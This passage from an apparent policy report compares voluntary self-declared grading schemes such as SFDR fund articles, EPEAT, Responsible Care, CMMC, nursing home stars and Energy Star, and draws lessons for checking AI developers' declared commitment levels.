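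The downgrades show that a large part of the Article 9 category depended on how managers read an unclear rule. They do not prove widespread dishonesty, because a manager whose fund followed an official EU climate benchmark could reasonably have thought it belonged in Article 9. Once the authorities had made the rule stricter and clearer, and managers expected to have to publish evidence, many chose a lower grade before anyone forced them to. The clarification and the disclosure rules came so close together that it is hard to tell which mattered more.

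The wave of downgrades ended quickly. The fund industry association EFAMA cites Morningstar's count of 41 in the third quarter of 2022, the quarter before the 307. There were only about a dozen in the first quarter of 2023, according to Sustainable Investor's *SFDR Level 2 Fuelled Article 9 Downgrades* (2023).

Reclassifying a fund made its label more accurate but did not require the manager to sell any investments. Similarly, the lax AI developers in the earlier audit example could stop claiming Level 3 without making their models any safer.

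#### How much the categories still told investors

The downgraded funds joined a category that was already growing because funds were moving up from Article 6. Managers moved 85 funds from Article 6 to Article 8 in the last quarter of 2022 and more than 260 in the first quarter of 2023. By mid-January 2023, Article 8 held 52% of EU fund assets, so an investor cannot learn much about a fund from its Article 8 classification.

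Self-classification still appears to have sorted funds to some extent. EU regulators had proposed a minimum level of sustainable investment for funds with "sustainable" in their names. Bioy and colleagues calculated that 93% of Article 9 funds would meet it, compared with 27% of the Article 8 funds that used the word. These figures came from managers' own data.

Few of the remaining Article 9 funds promised to meet the strict reading of the rule. Only 6.3% had a minimum target of 90% to 100% sustainable investments, and only 36 funds in Morningstar's sample aimed for 100%. A fund may hold more than its stated minimum, so some of the others may have complied in practice, but an investor could not tell this from the target.

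#### Replacing the articles with real labels

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing Articles 8 and 9 with categories designed as labels. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament reached a political agreement on 19 November 2026. On 4 December, the law firm Loyens & Loeff reported in *SFDR 2.0* (2026) that the final text was still to come. The new rules will apply two years after formal adoption and publication, according to the law firm William Fry's summary, *SFDR 2.0* (2026).

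There are three new categories:

- **Sustainable** funds contribute to sustainability goals.
- **Transition** funds invest in companies or projects that are on a credible path towards sustainability.
- **ESG Basics** funds take environmental, social and governance factors into account but do not meet the stricter requirements of the other two categories.

A fund in any category must invest at least 70% of its money in line with its sustainability strategy and exclude certain harmful industries. Only funds in a category will be able to make sustainability claims in their names and marketing. When the Commission published its proposal, Bredin (2025) warned in *European Commission Announces Overhaul Of SFDR Regime* that some existing Article 8 and 9 funds would have to change their investments to qualify.

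These rules address the main weakness of the old articles, which let managers decide whether a fund "promoted" certain characteristics, a word that could cover almost anything. Now an outsider with a list of the fund's holdings can check whether the qualifying investments reach 70%. The restriction on names and marketing also makes it harder for a manager to avoid the criteria by declaring no category while still advertising the fund as green.

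A Sustainable fund automatically meets the 70% threshold if it invests at least 20% in activities that qualify under the EU Taxonomy, an official list of environmentally sustainable activities. A Transition fund can count a fossil fuel company toward the threshold if the company spends at least 20% of its capital budget on such activities, increases that share over time, and has a dated plan for cutting its emissions in line with the Paris Agreement. Someone still has to judge whether that plan is credible. Managers of certain funds sold only to professional investors can opt out of the categories.

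Governments and legislators took more than five years to get from the original rules to this agreement, and the new labels will not apply for about two more. Before companies start declaring levels, a sponsor of AI commitment levels could write requirements that outsiders can test, which could save much of that time.

### EPEAT's checks on computers and other electronics

EPEAT is a public register of computers, phones and other electronics, run by the non-profit Global Electronics Council mainly for governments and other large buyers. Manufacturers declare which environmental criteria each product meets, such as those on hazardous materials, energy use and ease of recycling. Under the traditional scale, a bronze product meets every required criterion. A silver product also meets at least half of the optional ones, and a gold product at least three-quarters.

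Suppose a category has 20 required criteria and 40 optional ones. A gold laptop must meet all the required criteria and at least 30 optional ones. If the manufacturer claims exactly 30 optional criteria and an investigator rejects one of those claims, the laptop drops to silver. If an investigator finds that the laptop fails a required criterion and the manufacturer cannot fix the problem, the laptop is removed from the register.

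EPEAT calls for investigations after products are on the register. Investigators choose products and criteria to examine, and ask manufacturers for evidence. For some criteria, a laboratory can test a product or take it apart. A manufacturer that fails has to correct the problem or withdraw the claim, and EPEAT publishes the outcome. A manufacturer can therefore declare a product gold before an outside examiner has approved every claim, but it knows it may have to provide proof later.

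#### What a non-conformity rate means

A non-conformity rate is the share of investigated claims that turned out to be unsupported. It is easy to misread, because each investigation may cover only one of the many criteria behind a grade. If investigators check one claim on each of 100 laptops and reject ten, the rate is 10%. This does not mean that 90% of the laptops deserve their grades. A gold laptop in the example above rests on at least 50 claims. If each had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, only about one laptop in 200 would have no false claims:

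0.9<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.005

Even with a 1% chance of error for each claim, about 40% of the laptops would have at least one false claim. The true share could be much smaller because errors are not independent, and a manufacturer with poor records will probably get several claims wrong. Many wrong claims would also leave the grade unchanged, because a manufacturer can claim more optional criteria than it needs.

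Investigators who concentrate on manufacturers or criteria that have caused trouble before will find more false claims than a random sample would contain. This is a sensible way to use a small budget, but the resulting rate is weak evidence about the register as a whole. A falling rate might mean that manufacturers have become more careful or that investigators have moved on to easier criteria.

EPEAT's rules show how it can catch a false claim, but not how many of its bronze, silver and gold grades are correct. To publish a meaningful figure for the share of correct grades, an AI scheme could audit some companies at random and others because of specific concerns, and report the two groups separately.

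#### Why manufacturers stay

Checks give a company a reason to leave a scheme, unless leaving is expensive. In July 2012, Apple withdrew its products from EPEAT. San Francisco officials then said the city would stop buying Apple's computers because city rules required EPEAT registration. Apple returned within days and called its withdrawal a mistake.

It is unclear how much the lost sales mattered to Apple, because the city was a small customer and the company also faced public criticism. But the episode shows how buyers can support a scheme that has no legal power over its members. A manufacturer that refuses to declare a grade cannot sell to a customer that requires one. The UN Global Compact can expel a member, but expulsion is a weaker threat if few customers ask about membership.

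### What made EPEAT different, and how far AI can copy it

The four schemes divided the work of declaring and checking differently:

| Scheme | What the company declared | Who checked it | What happened to the grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRI application levels | How much its report covered | Optional check of the level; outside verification of the report for a plus | Abolished in the 2013 guidelines |
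| UN Global Compact levels | What its report contained, and any advanced practices | No outside verification required for Advanced | Dropped when a questionnaire replaced the reports |
| SFDR Articles 8 and 9 | Which legal description fitted a fund | Financial regulators, after the fund had classified itself | New categories agreed in November 2026 |
| EPEAT | Which criteria a product met | Investigators chosen by the scheme, for a sample of claims | Still used, with criteria that change over time |

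Outside checks alone do not explain the difference, because most of the reports Boiral studied had outside verification too. Each company hired its own verifier to examine a report it had written, whereas EPEAT's investigators can choose a claim, examine the product behind it, and lower or remove the grade if the claim is false. Correcting a few figures in an A+ report would not have changed the A, because the letter depended on how many indicators the report covered.

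EPEAT's investigators also check relatively specific claims, such as how much of a restricted substance is in a plastic case, which a laboratory can measure. An examiner checking whether a fund "promotes" social characteristics would first have had to decide what that meant. The SFDR downgrades suggest that clearer rules can improve declarations even before an examiner checks them, at least when companies expect regulators and investors to look at the evidence.

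Some of this would transfer easily to AI. Under the invented levels, anyone could easily check whether a developer had published its test results, and an auditor could compare a data centre with a stated security standard. A scheme could also audit every leading developer each year instead of relying on a sample, because there are few of them. Governments buy AI services as well as computers, and could require a verified level in their contracts.

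Other parts would be harder to copy. An investigator can buy a laptop from a shop without the manufacturer knowing, but an auditor needs the developer's permission to see its security logs or unreleased models, so the developer knows when an audit is happening. A developer can also change its model, filters or staff access the day after an audit, whereas a laptop's case stays the same after it leaves the factory.

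EPEAT grades describe products that already exist, but nobody can fully test the Level 3 promise to delay an unsafe release until the company misses its security standard and has to decide whether to delay. Before then, an auditor could check whether somebody has the authority to stop a release, but not whether that person would use it.

Mistakes are also easier to correct in the older schemes. If a laptop does not deserve gold, EPEAT can change its grade and the buyer still has a working computer. If attackers steal a model's weights because a Level 3 company falsely claimed to protect them, lowering the company's level will not get the weights back. Checking a sample of claims after companies declare them may be enough for computers, but for the most dangerous models an auditor would need to check the security standard before the company relies on it.

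## Whether members of voluntary environmental programmes improved

A company can deserve the grade it declares and still behave as it would have without the scheme. To learn whether joining a voluntary programme changes what companies do, researchers have to compare members with similar companies that stayed out. Without that comparison, any improvement across an industry makes its programme look effective. US chemical companies, for example, cut their toxic emissions, weighted by toxicity, by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. The industry had launched a voluntary programme called Responsible Care early in that period and could easily have credited it with the reduction.

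### Responsible Care under self-assessment

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, created Responsible Care in 1989. Public opinion had turned against chemical companies, partly because of the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Polls suggested that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for the mistakes of careless ones.

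Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained over 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox give the example of a requirement to keep reducing waste, which a company could meet by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and the chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

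King and Lenox tested the programme with data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a US government register to which factories have had to report their emissions of listed chemicals since 1987. They followed 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, until 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, but these members were large and owned about a third of the facilities. They estimated each facility's expected emissions from its size and line of business, then measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the estimate.

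Companies that were dirtier than their industry's norm were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. Members also improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began. In one of King and Lenox's estimates, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about two. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it. Members could also cite their membership after an accident, which may have reduced the pressure on them to improve.

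The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared the same companies before and after a change in membership, members' slower progress relative to their industry was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left, so this test could have missed a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier by comparison.

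#### Separating the programme from the companies that join it

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account for the fact that companies choose whether to join Responsible Care. In an earlier version of their study, toxic air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants between 1990 and 2000, and by only 2.6% a year at other plants. The programme may not have caused this difference, because dirtier companies were more likely to join, and King and Lenox had found that dirtier companies improve faster anyway, possibly because they have not yet made the easy cuts.

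When a company joins Responsible Care, all its plants become members. Suppose local regulators press the chemical company Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, and Dow joins partly as a result. Its plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore used the characteristics of a company's other plants to predict whether a given plant was a member, which let them compare plants that were alike except for the programme.

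The published study covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than statistically equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equalled between three and four years of that decline.

This method works only if pressure in New Jersey has no other effect on pollution in Louisiana. If Dow responded by moving its dirtiest production south, the calculation would attribute the extra pollution to Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested this assumption statistically, but such tests can't rule out every problem. The size of the effect also changed between versions. In the version with 2,735 plants, they had found no average reduction in pollution per employee, and only some of their calculations showed an increase, of 7% to 9%. All these results count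 against the claim that the programme reduced emissions, but they differ on how much harm it did, if any.

#### Fewer accidents

The same two economists found that Responsible Care did much better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year. That is a 69.3% fall, which implies a drop from about 4.3 to 1.3.

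A second method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, also found a reduction, but a smaller one of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The larger estimate assumes that regulatory pressure over pollution affects accidents only by making companies more likely to join. That may be wrong, because a company that expects more inspections might become more careful about everything.

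One possible explanation is that companies benefit from preventing accidents. An explosion destroys equipment, stops production and attracts press coverage, while a gradual rise in emissions mostly harms other people, few of whom notice. King and Lenox had argued that a programme without penalties can still spread good practices if those practices also benefit the companies that adopt them. AI pledges might follow the same pattern. A developer has some reason to protect model weights from theft without being forced, because the weights are a valuable asset, but delaying a finished model mainly benefits the public and the developer's rivals.

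### After outside auditors arrived

The trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, made outside certification compulsory from 2005. This gave researchers an unusually good chance to see what auditors add to a self-assessed programme, because they could compare the change at members' plants with the change at other plants over the same years.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had, on average, no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant effect on accidents either.

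What the auditors checked helps to explain this. According to a draft of the emissions study (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado 2013), accredited firms visited each company's headquarters and some of its facilities to check that it had a management system for setting environmental goals, assessing progress and meeting them. The certificate did not require any particular level of emissions, so a plant could pass by setting itself an easy goal and documenting its progress well.

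Government rules also came to cover more of the activities in the original Responsible Care codes, rising from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002. By the time the auditors arrived, non-members had to do most of the same things, so there was less for certification to change. This partly supports the idea that voluntary practice can come before regulation, although the overlap does not show that the codes caused the laws.

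Auditors may still be useful, because certification could have had a real effect that was too small for either study to detect. Both studies measured the effect of adding certification to a programme that many companies had belonged to for 15 years. Effects on accidents are especially hard to detect because accidents are rare. But the results show that a scheme can have outsiders judge companies without producing a visible improvement, if the outsiders judge the wrong thing.

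### Ski resorts that assessed themselves

The US National Ski Areas Association (NSAA) founded the Sustainable Slopes programme in 2000. Resorts that sign its charter agree to review their environmental record, set goals and assess their own performance each year. The programme had 178 signatories after five years, according to *Clearing the Air on Sustainable Slopes*, an article in the ski industry trade publication SAM Magazine.

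*Is Greener Whiter?* (Rivera and De Leon, 2004) compared ski areas in the western United States that had joined a voluntary environmental programme with ones that had not. An outside group tended to give members lower environmental ratings. Rivera and De Leon blamed the programme's lack of specific standards, outside oversight and penalties for poor performance.

Their comparison cannot show that joining made resorts worse. Resorts under pressure from government agencies, local environmental groups and public opinion were more likely to join, and a resort with a poor record probably faces more of that pressure. According to the literature review in Vidovic and colleagues' draft, a 2006 study by Rivera, De Leon and Koerber found that membership was not associated with better performance. This is a milder conclusion than the one from 2004, but it still gives skiers no reason to treat membership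 as a sign of a greener resort.

The ratings are also open to dispute. They came from the Ski Area Citizens' Coalition, an environmental group that publishes report cards on resorts. SAM Magazine's *Academics, Areas Differ on Sustainable Slopes* (2004) reported that the industry called these data inappropriate and said they ignored much of what resorts did for the environment. The researchers replied that no other third-party information was available. In a scorecard covered by the Los Angeles Times' *Ski resorts barely make eco grade*, 70% of each grade depended on how much the resort had expanded in the previous five years.

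With that weighting, a resort that built new runs and scored zero on expansion could get at most 30 out of 100, even with perfect recycling, water and energy policies, while a resort that built nothing could get 70 while ignoring all three. If growing resorts were more likely to join Sustainable Slopes, members would receive lower grades whether or not they kept their promises. Penalising expansion is defensible, since new runs can destroy habitat, but the charter's signatories had not promised to stop growing.

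By 2005 the NSAA was considering levels for the programme. People involved told SAM Magazine that a resort might reach gold by winning an environmental award two years running, meeting a green building standard, or getting outside certification of its environmental plan or claims. Auden Schendler of the Aspen Skiing Company, who had criticised the programme for failing to evolve, thought resorts would be embarrassed not to be at a higher level. All three routes improved on self-assessment alone because they involved other evidence, though skiers would learn little from a green building about the water a resort used to make snow. More than 200 ski areas now belong to the programme, which offers them a set of badges, according to NSAA's *Sustainable Slopes*.

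### Early and late joiners

A company that joins a programme late can benefit from the reputation that earlier members built. Suppose 20 companies join a programme and each cuts its emissions by 10%. A twenty-first then joins and cuts nothing. The average reduction falls only to 9.5%, so the programme still looks good. A customer who sees only the membership list will give the newcomer as much credit as the founders.

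Some evidence of this pattern comes from companies certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Vidovic and colleagues' draft cites a 2009 study by Russo, who found that early adopters had lower emissions and that emissions fell the longer a facility operated under the standard. The first companies to sign the White House AI commitments likewise had higher average scores than those that signed two months later.

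But early joiners may be better companies, or may find the requirements easier to meet. Responsible Care also only partly fits the pattern. King and Lenox found little difference between the companies that joined after 1990 and the existing members, and no sign that heavily polluting companies were rushing to join. They found that late entrants' performance did not change significantly after joining, but the founding members had not performed well enough to make the newcomers look like free riders.

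An AI scheme could make free riding easier to spot by publishing the date each company declared its level and what the company did before and after. A company that declares Level 2 after years of publishing its test results has changed little, but customers can see that it meets that part of the level. They don't yet have that evidence for a company that declares Level 2 the week before a legislative hearing and has published no results.

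### Programmes with better results

33/50, a voluntary US government programme, set a much clearer goal than Responsible Care. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) describes how the programme asked companies to cut certain emissions and waste by 33% in 1992 and 50% in 1995. Anyone with the figures could see whether a company had met these targets.

It is less clear that the programme caused the cuts. According to Innes and Sam's *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (2008), one early study found that it led to significant reductions, but Vidovic and Khanna argued in 2007 that the effect disappears after accounting for changes over time. If members cut their emissions by 50% while comparable companies outside the programme cut theirs by 48%, the programme accounts for at most two percentage points of the cut. Outsiders can use a clear target to check whether a company kept its promise, but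 they still need a comparison group to learn whether the promise changed its behaviour.

ISO 14001 has had more favourable results than Responsible Care, and its certificates have always required outside audits. Potoski and Prakash suggest that companies break environmental rules either deliberately or through ignorance, and that the standard addresses both. Outside auditors make deliberate violations harder, and the standard reduces ignorance by making managers look for the root causes of their violations.

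Potoski and Prakash, and separately Toffel, found that facilities certified to ISO 14001 cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, but another study from 2005 found a weak negative effect. Responsible Care's certification system was modelled on ISO 14001, so its disappointing results also give reason to doubt that this type of audit works reliably. Companies choose whether to get ISO 14001 certification, whereas the American Chemistry Council imposed Responsible Care certification on all its members at once. Some of ISO 14001's apparent success may therefore come from the kind of company that volunteers for it.

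The most encouraging example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a body run by US nuclear operators that assesses their plants. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It had few members, and government regulation limited competition between them. It could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

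Rees's account is a case study without a comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that a programme's effect is hard to identify when nearly every company in a concentrated industry joins at the same time. Nuclear safety might have improved anyway as operators gained experience and regulators became stricter.

These programmes had little in common, but each had something that early Responsible Care lacked: the 33/50 programme had a numerical target, ISO 14001 had auditors, and the nuclear institute had a regulator that could close a plant. According to Environmental Protection's report on Darnall and Sides's review of nine studies, specific and challenging goals also lead to better performance. King and Lenox concluded from their own work that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", meaning people who can find out how a company is performing and have no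 stake in protecting it. They offered this as a hypothesis, and evidence from a handful of programmes can't support much more than that.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

Early Responsible Care resembles many AI pledges. Its members shared a bad reputation, made promises to reassure the public, set their own targets and judged their own progress. King and Lenox point out that a trade association in this position can help its members by improving public opinion instead of reducing pollution. AI developers could likewise improve public opinion without making their systems safer.

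But researchers could discover that Responsible Care was not reducing emissions because chemical companies had to report them. Nobody could run an equivalent study of AI pledges today:

| What a comparison needs | US chemical industry | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| A measure of harm | Pounds of each listed chemical | No agreed measure of how safe a company's models are |
| Figures from before the programme | Emissions reports from 1987 | No consistent record from before the 2023 pledges |
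| Similar companies outside it | More than 1,000 | Few, because most leading developers have signed something |
| Enough cases | Thousands of plants | Perhaps a dozen developers of the most capable models |

Even pollution was hard to measure, because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others. King and Lenox weighted the chemicals using the government's thresholds for reporting accidental spills, so a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. Their weights had a correlation of only 0.43 with another set that the government was developing. But they at least knew how many pounds each factory had reported, so they could check their findings using different weights. The findings held when they used a set from Purdue University.

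AI researchers disagree about what to count. They could count how often a model helps with a dangerous request, but companies test different requests and set different thresholds. They could instead count incidents in which models break into other systems, but a company with better monitoring would detect more incidents and look worse. Responsible Care's members may have had a similar problem if they reported their emissions more carefully than other companies did.

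Serious accidents are a clearer measure, but there are too few AI developers for accident counts to be much use. If twelve developers, each counted as one site, had accidents at the rate implied by the chemical study (about 4.3 a year per 100 sites), they would have about one every two years between them. If a pledge reduced accidents by as much as the larger estimate for Responsible Care, they would have about one every six years. It could take decades to tell these rates apart, and by then the models would be very different from those the pledge was written for.

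Outsiders can check much sooner whether developers keep particular promises. They can count the models a company released without publishing test results, or measure how long it took to fix a security flaw that an auditor found. These figures would show whether a Level 2 company meets that level's requirements, but not how much safer its models are as a result, because nobody knows how much risk each precaution removes.

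King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs "would be almost impossible" in many industries. Theirs was possible because the law required both members and non-members to report emissions. An equivalent rule for AI would require every large developer, whether or not it had declared a level, to report the same facts, such as thefts of model weights and releases without prior testing. Researchers would still lack a measure of safety, but they could see whether companies that declare a high level behave differently from those that declare none.

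## How self-assessed scores compare with later inspections

Reporting rules help outsiders only if the reports are accurate. In three US programmes, outsiders later checked what defence contractors, nursing homes and appliance makers had claimed, and the results give some idea of how accurate self-reports are.

### Defence contractors' cybersecurity scores

The US Department of Defense buys from about 200,000 companies. Many hold sensitive but unclassified information, such as engineering drawings, and must meet the 110 security requirements in the NIST SP 800-171 standard. Since 2020, these contractors have had to score themselves against the standard and enter the result in a government database.

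Under the Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology, Version 1.2.1* (2020), a company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, depending on how much the gap matters for security. The lowest possible score is −203, according to Secureframe's *DoD Assessment Methodology*. Partial credit is rare, according to eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*. One exception is multi-factor authentication, which requires users to prove their identity in more than one way. A company loses five points if it has none, but three if it covers only remote and privileged users.

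A company that misses ten five-point requirements gets the same score, 60, as one that misses 50 one-point requirements, although the first is probably much easier to break into.

The government calls a contractor's own score a Basic assessment. It can follow this with a Medium or High assessment, both defined in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021). Both begin with a review of the contractor's score. In a High assessment, officials also examine the company's documents thoroughly and have the contractor demonstrate that its security works as described.

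#### What the inspectors found

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) predates the numerical scores, but the contractors had already agreed to the standard in their contracts. The auditors selected 26 companies, dropped 17 for reasons such as expired contracts, and added one they had visited before. They found that the resulting ten companies did not consistently protect the information.

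A later audit by the DoD Office of Inspector General found similar faults. Five contractors did not use automated controls to restrict removable media such as USB drives, four left unused accounts active, and two did not encrypt workstation hard drives. The auditors blamed the Pentagon's contracting officers, who had not verified that the companies complied.

The Pentagon's assessment centre found that three-quarters of the 220 contractors it examined over three years had not implemented baseline controls, according to README's *Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push*. A contractor that truthfully gave itself 70 points would still count as a failure because it had not met every requirement, so the finding does not show how many contractors lied about their scores.

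MORSECORP, a contractor that later settled a federal fraud case, gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142, which is 246 points lower. MORSECORP did not correct its score in the government database until June 2023, according to the US Justice Department's 2025 announcement. This case is known because a whistleblower sued the company, so it is a poor guide to the size of a typical error.

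#### The certification that followed

The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 in response to the 2019 audit, and simplified it in 2024. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes CMMC's three levels, which are unrelated to the invented Levels 1 to 3.

| CMMC level | Information the company handles | Requirements | Who assesses it |
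|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | The company or, if the information is defence-related, an accredited outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | 110, plus 24 stricter ones | Government assessors, every three years |

Companies at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply. The Pentagon sets the level for each contract based on the information involved, so a contractor cannot avoid an outside assessment by choosing a lower level.

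At Level 2 of the certification, a company that scores at least 88 of the 110 points can receive conditional status if its remaining faults are relatively minor and it fixes them within 180 days. Companies that assess themselves can also use this route, so one whose honest score is 85 has a strong incentive to report three more points.

CMMC has been in Phase 1, which requires only self-assessments, since 10 November 2025. Phase 2 would have required outside certification for many contracts a year later, but the Pentagon suspended Phase 2 on 13 July 2026 (DoD CIO, 2026). The suspension also covers Level 3's government assessments, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). In September, the Pentagon told its contracting officers to remove requirements for third-party assessments. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that Phase 2 was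 still paused at the time of a congressional hearing on 18 November.

The Pentagon suspended the Phase 2 requirements of CMMC, its cybersecurity certification programme for contractors, mainly because of cost. One witness at a hearing ran a five-person company that had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for an assessment, pay the assessor and fix any faults. The Pentagon argued that such costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026). During the suspension, it is relying on self-assessments and selected government-led assessments.

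The programme also risked having too few assessors. By December 2025, it had authorised 92 outside firms to carry out assessments. In 2021, a Pentagon official had expected about 40,000 contractors to need an outside assessment. If that estimate was right, each firm would have to assess about 145 contractors a year to cover them all every three years. GAO warned that the Pentagon had not documented how it would handle a shortage.

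Some large contractors may continue to require outside checks of their suppliers. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports that only 23.3% of the main contractors in a survey said they were relaxing their requirements. The survey came from Redspin, which has an interest in the assessment business, so its optimism about certification deserves some caution.

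### Nursing homes' self-reported stars

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, has rated nursing homes from one to five stars since 2008. The overall rating starts with the stars a home receives from government health inspectors. Under the original rules, a home could gain one star for good staffing and another for good quality measures, such as how many residents had bedsores. The homes supplied the figures for both, so a home that inspectors gave three stars could reach five on its own data.

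In *Winning at All Costs* (2018), Han, Yaraghi and Gopal found that changes in a California nursing home's rating were associated with changes in its profits, which gave homes a financial incentive to raise their ratings. This incentive did not always lead to better service, and they concluded that it could lead homes to inflate their self-reported figures. Using a statistical model, they identified 6% to 8.5% of homes as likely inflators. The model cannot prove that any particular home lied, but it could help Medicare decide which ones to audit first.

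Staffing data became easier to check in 2018, when Medicare began calculating nursing homes' staffing ratings from payroll records. Before that, homes reported their staffing for only the two weeks before an inspection. Seven in ten homes had lower staffing under the new method, by an average of 12%, according to Rau's 2018 analysis for Kaiser Health News and The New York Times.

Many of the old figures may have been accurate but unrepresentative. *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations* (Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski, 2019) found that staffing rose around annual inspections and dropped afterwards. A home could bring in extra nurses for the fortnight, report them accurately, and still mislead families about the rest of the year. The two methods also count hours somewhat differently, so part of the 12% may not reflect exaggeration.

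Payroll records did not correct the quality measures. Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020) compared homes' reports of residents' falls with hospital bills sent to Medicare. Homes reported only 57.5% of the 150,828 falls that caused major injuries. Some of the missing reports may have been clerical failures, but even those make a home look safer than one that records every fall.

### Energy Star's invented products

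Energy Star is a US government label for energy-efficient products. Before 2011, manufacturers of most products could qualify by submitting their own efficiency figures. To test this process, the GAO invented four companies and applied for the label on 20 fictitious products (*Energy Star Program*, 2010).

Energy Star approved 15 of the 20 invented products, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. It rejected two and did not respond about the other three. Real companies that saw two of the invented firms listed as Energy Star partners contacted them to buy products.

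Only four of the 20 products required independent verification. The verification worked for two of them because the programme had chosen the firm to do it. For another, the GAO got past the requirement by falsely certifying that its product met a safety standard, and nobody checked the claim.

The test showed that a dishonest company could easily get the label, but not how many real companies had done so. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which ran the programme with the Department of Energy, replied that 98% of products in a recent round of testing had met or exceeded the standard. Both findings can be true. The application process would have caught almost no dishonest manufacturers, but most manufacturers may have been honest, perhaps because rivals could buy and test their products.

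Since 2011, a product has qualified for the label only after a recognised laboratory has tested it and an independent certifier has reviewed the results. Certifiers also arrange tests of a sample of products already on sale.

### Three causes of a wrong score

A company may score itself wrongly because it has misread a requirement, because it is overconfident, or because it is deliberately inflating its score. Each cause needs a different remedy:

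| Cause | What an inspector might see | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | Many companies make the same mistake, some to their own disadvantage | Clearer wording, worked examples and a place to ask questions |
| Overconfidence | Staff sincerely believe they comply but have little evidence | Proof for each requirement, and a trial inspection |
| Deliberate inflation | The company's own records contradict its claim | Data it cannot easily alter, unannounced checks and penalties |

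Defence contractors commonly misread the rules. A private assessor's 2019 report, published by Cybersecurity Ventures, cited an industry survey in which fewer than 60% of respondents had read the cybersecurity clause in their contracts. Half of those who had read it found it hard to understand. An honest contractor might encrypt all its sensitive data and claim full credit, without realising that it loses three points if the government has not validated its encryption software.

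Misreading can also make a company too cautious. Witnesses at the November hearing complained that the Pentagon marks sensitive information so inconsistently that companies sometimes protect a whole package of data when only a small part requires it. Clearer marking might solve the problem, but more frequent inspections would not.

Overconfidence is harder to fix with better instructions, because the company already thinks it understands them. MeriTalk reported a survey of contractors in which 96% were confident their score would survive a review, but only 60% had a current score in the government database. At least 36% were therefore confident about a score that was missing or out of date. The private assessor's clients in 2019 knew about the rules and wanted to comply, but had implemented only 39% of the controls on average, and none had implemented all of them.

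The share of contractors with high confidence in their readiness has since fallen, from 94% in 2024 to 65% in 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). The approach of outside assessments may have led some companies to examine their readiness more closely, although they may also have been reacting to changes in the rules. Among surveyed contractors that had been through a third-party assessment, nearly all had paid for outside help and 63% said they had passed at the first attempt, MeriTalk reported.

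Deliberate inflation is difficult to distinguish from overconfidence using scores alone. Suppose inspectors correct 100 of a company's answers. If 52 were too generous and 48 too harsh, the company was probably confused. If 95 were too generous, it was biased in its own favour, but the inspectors would still need to find out what the company knew and when to determine whether anyone had lied. MORSECORP's score of 104 could have been a sincere mistake in 2021, but that cannot explain the 11 months after the consultant had told the company its real score.

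The wrong remedy can make matters worse. Clearer instructions may only teach a lying company what to claim. Harsh penalties for honest mistakes may persuade careful companies to declare nothing or to stop recording their faults. Penalties make more sense for false claims that a company knew about or took no care to avoid, such as the inaccurate assessments alleged in a $13 million settlement described in The Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026).

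### When little depends on the score

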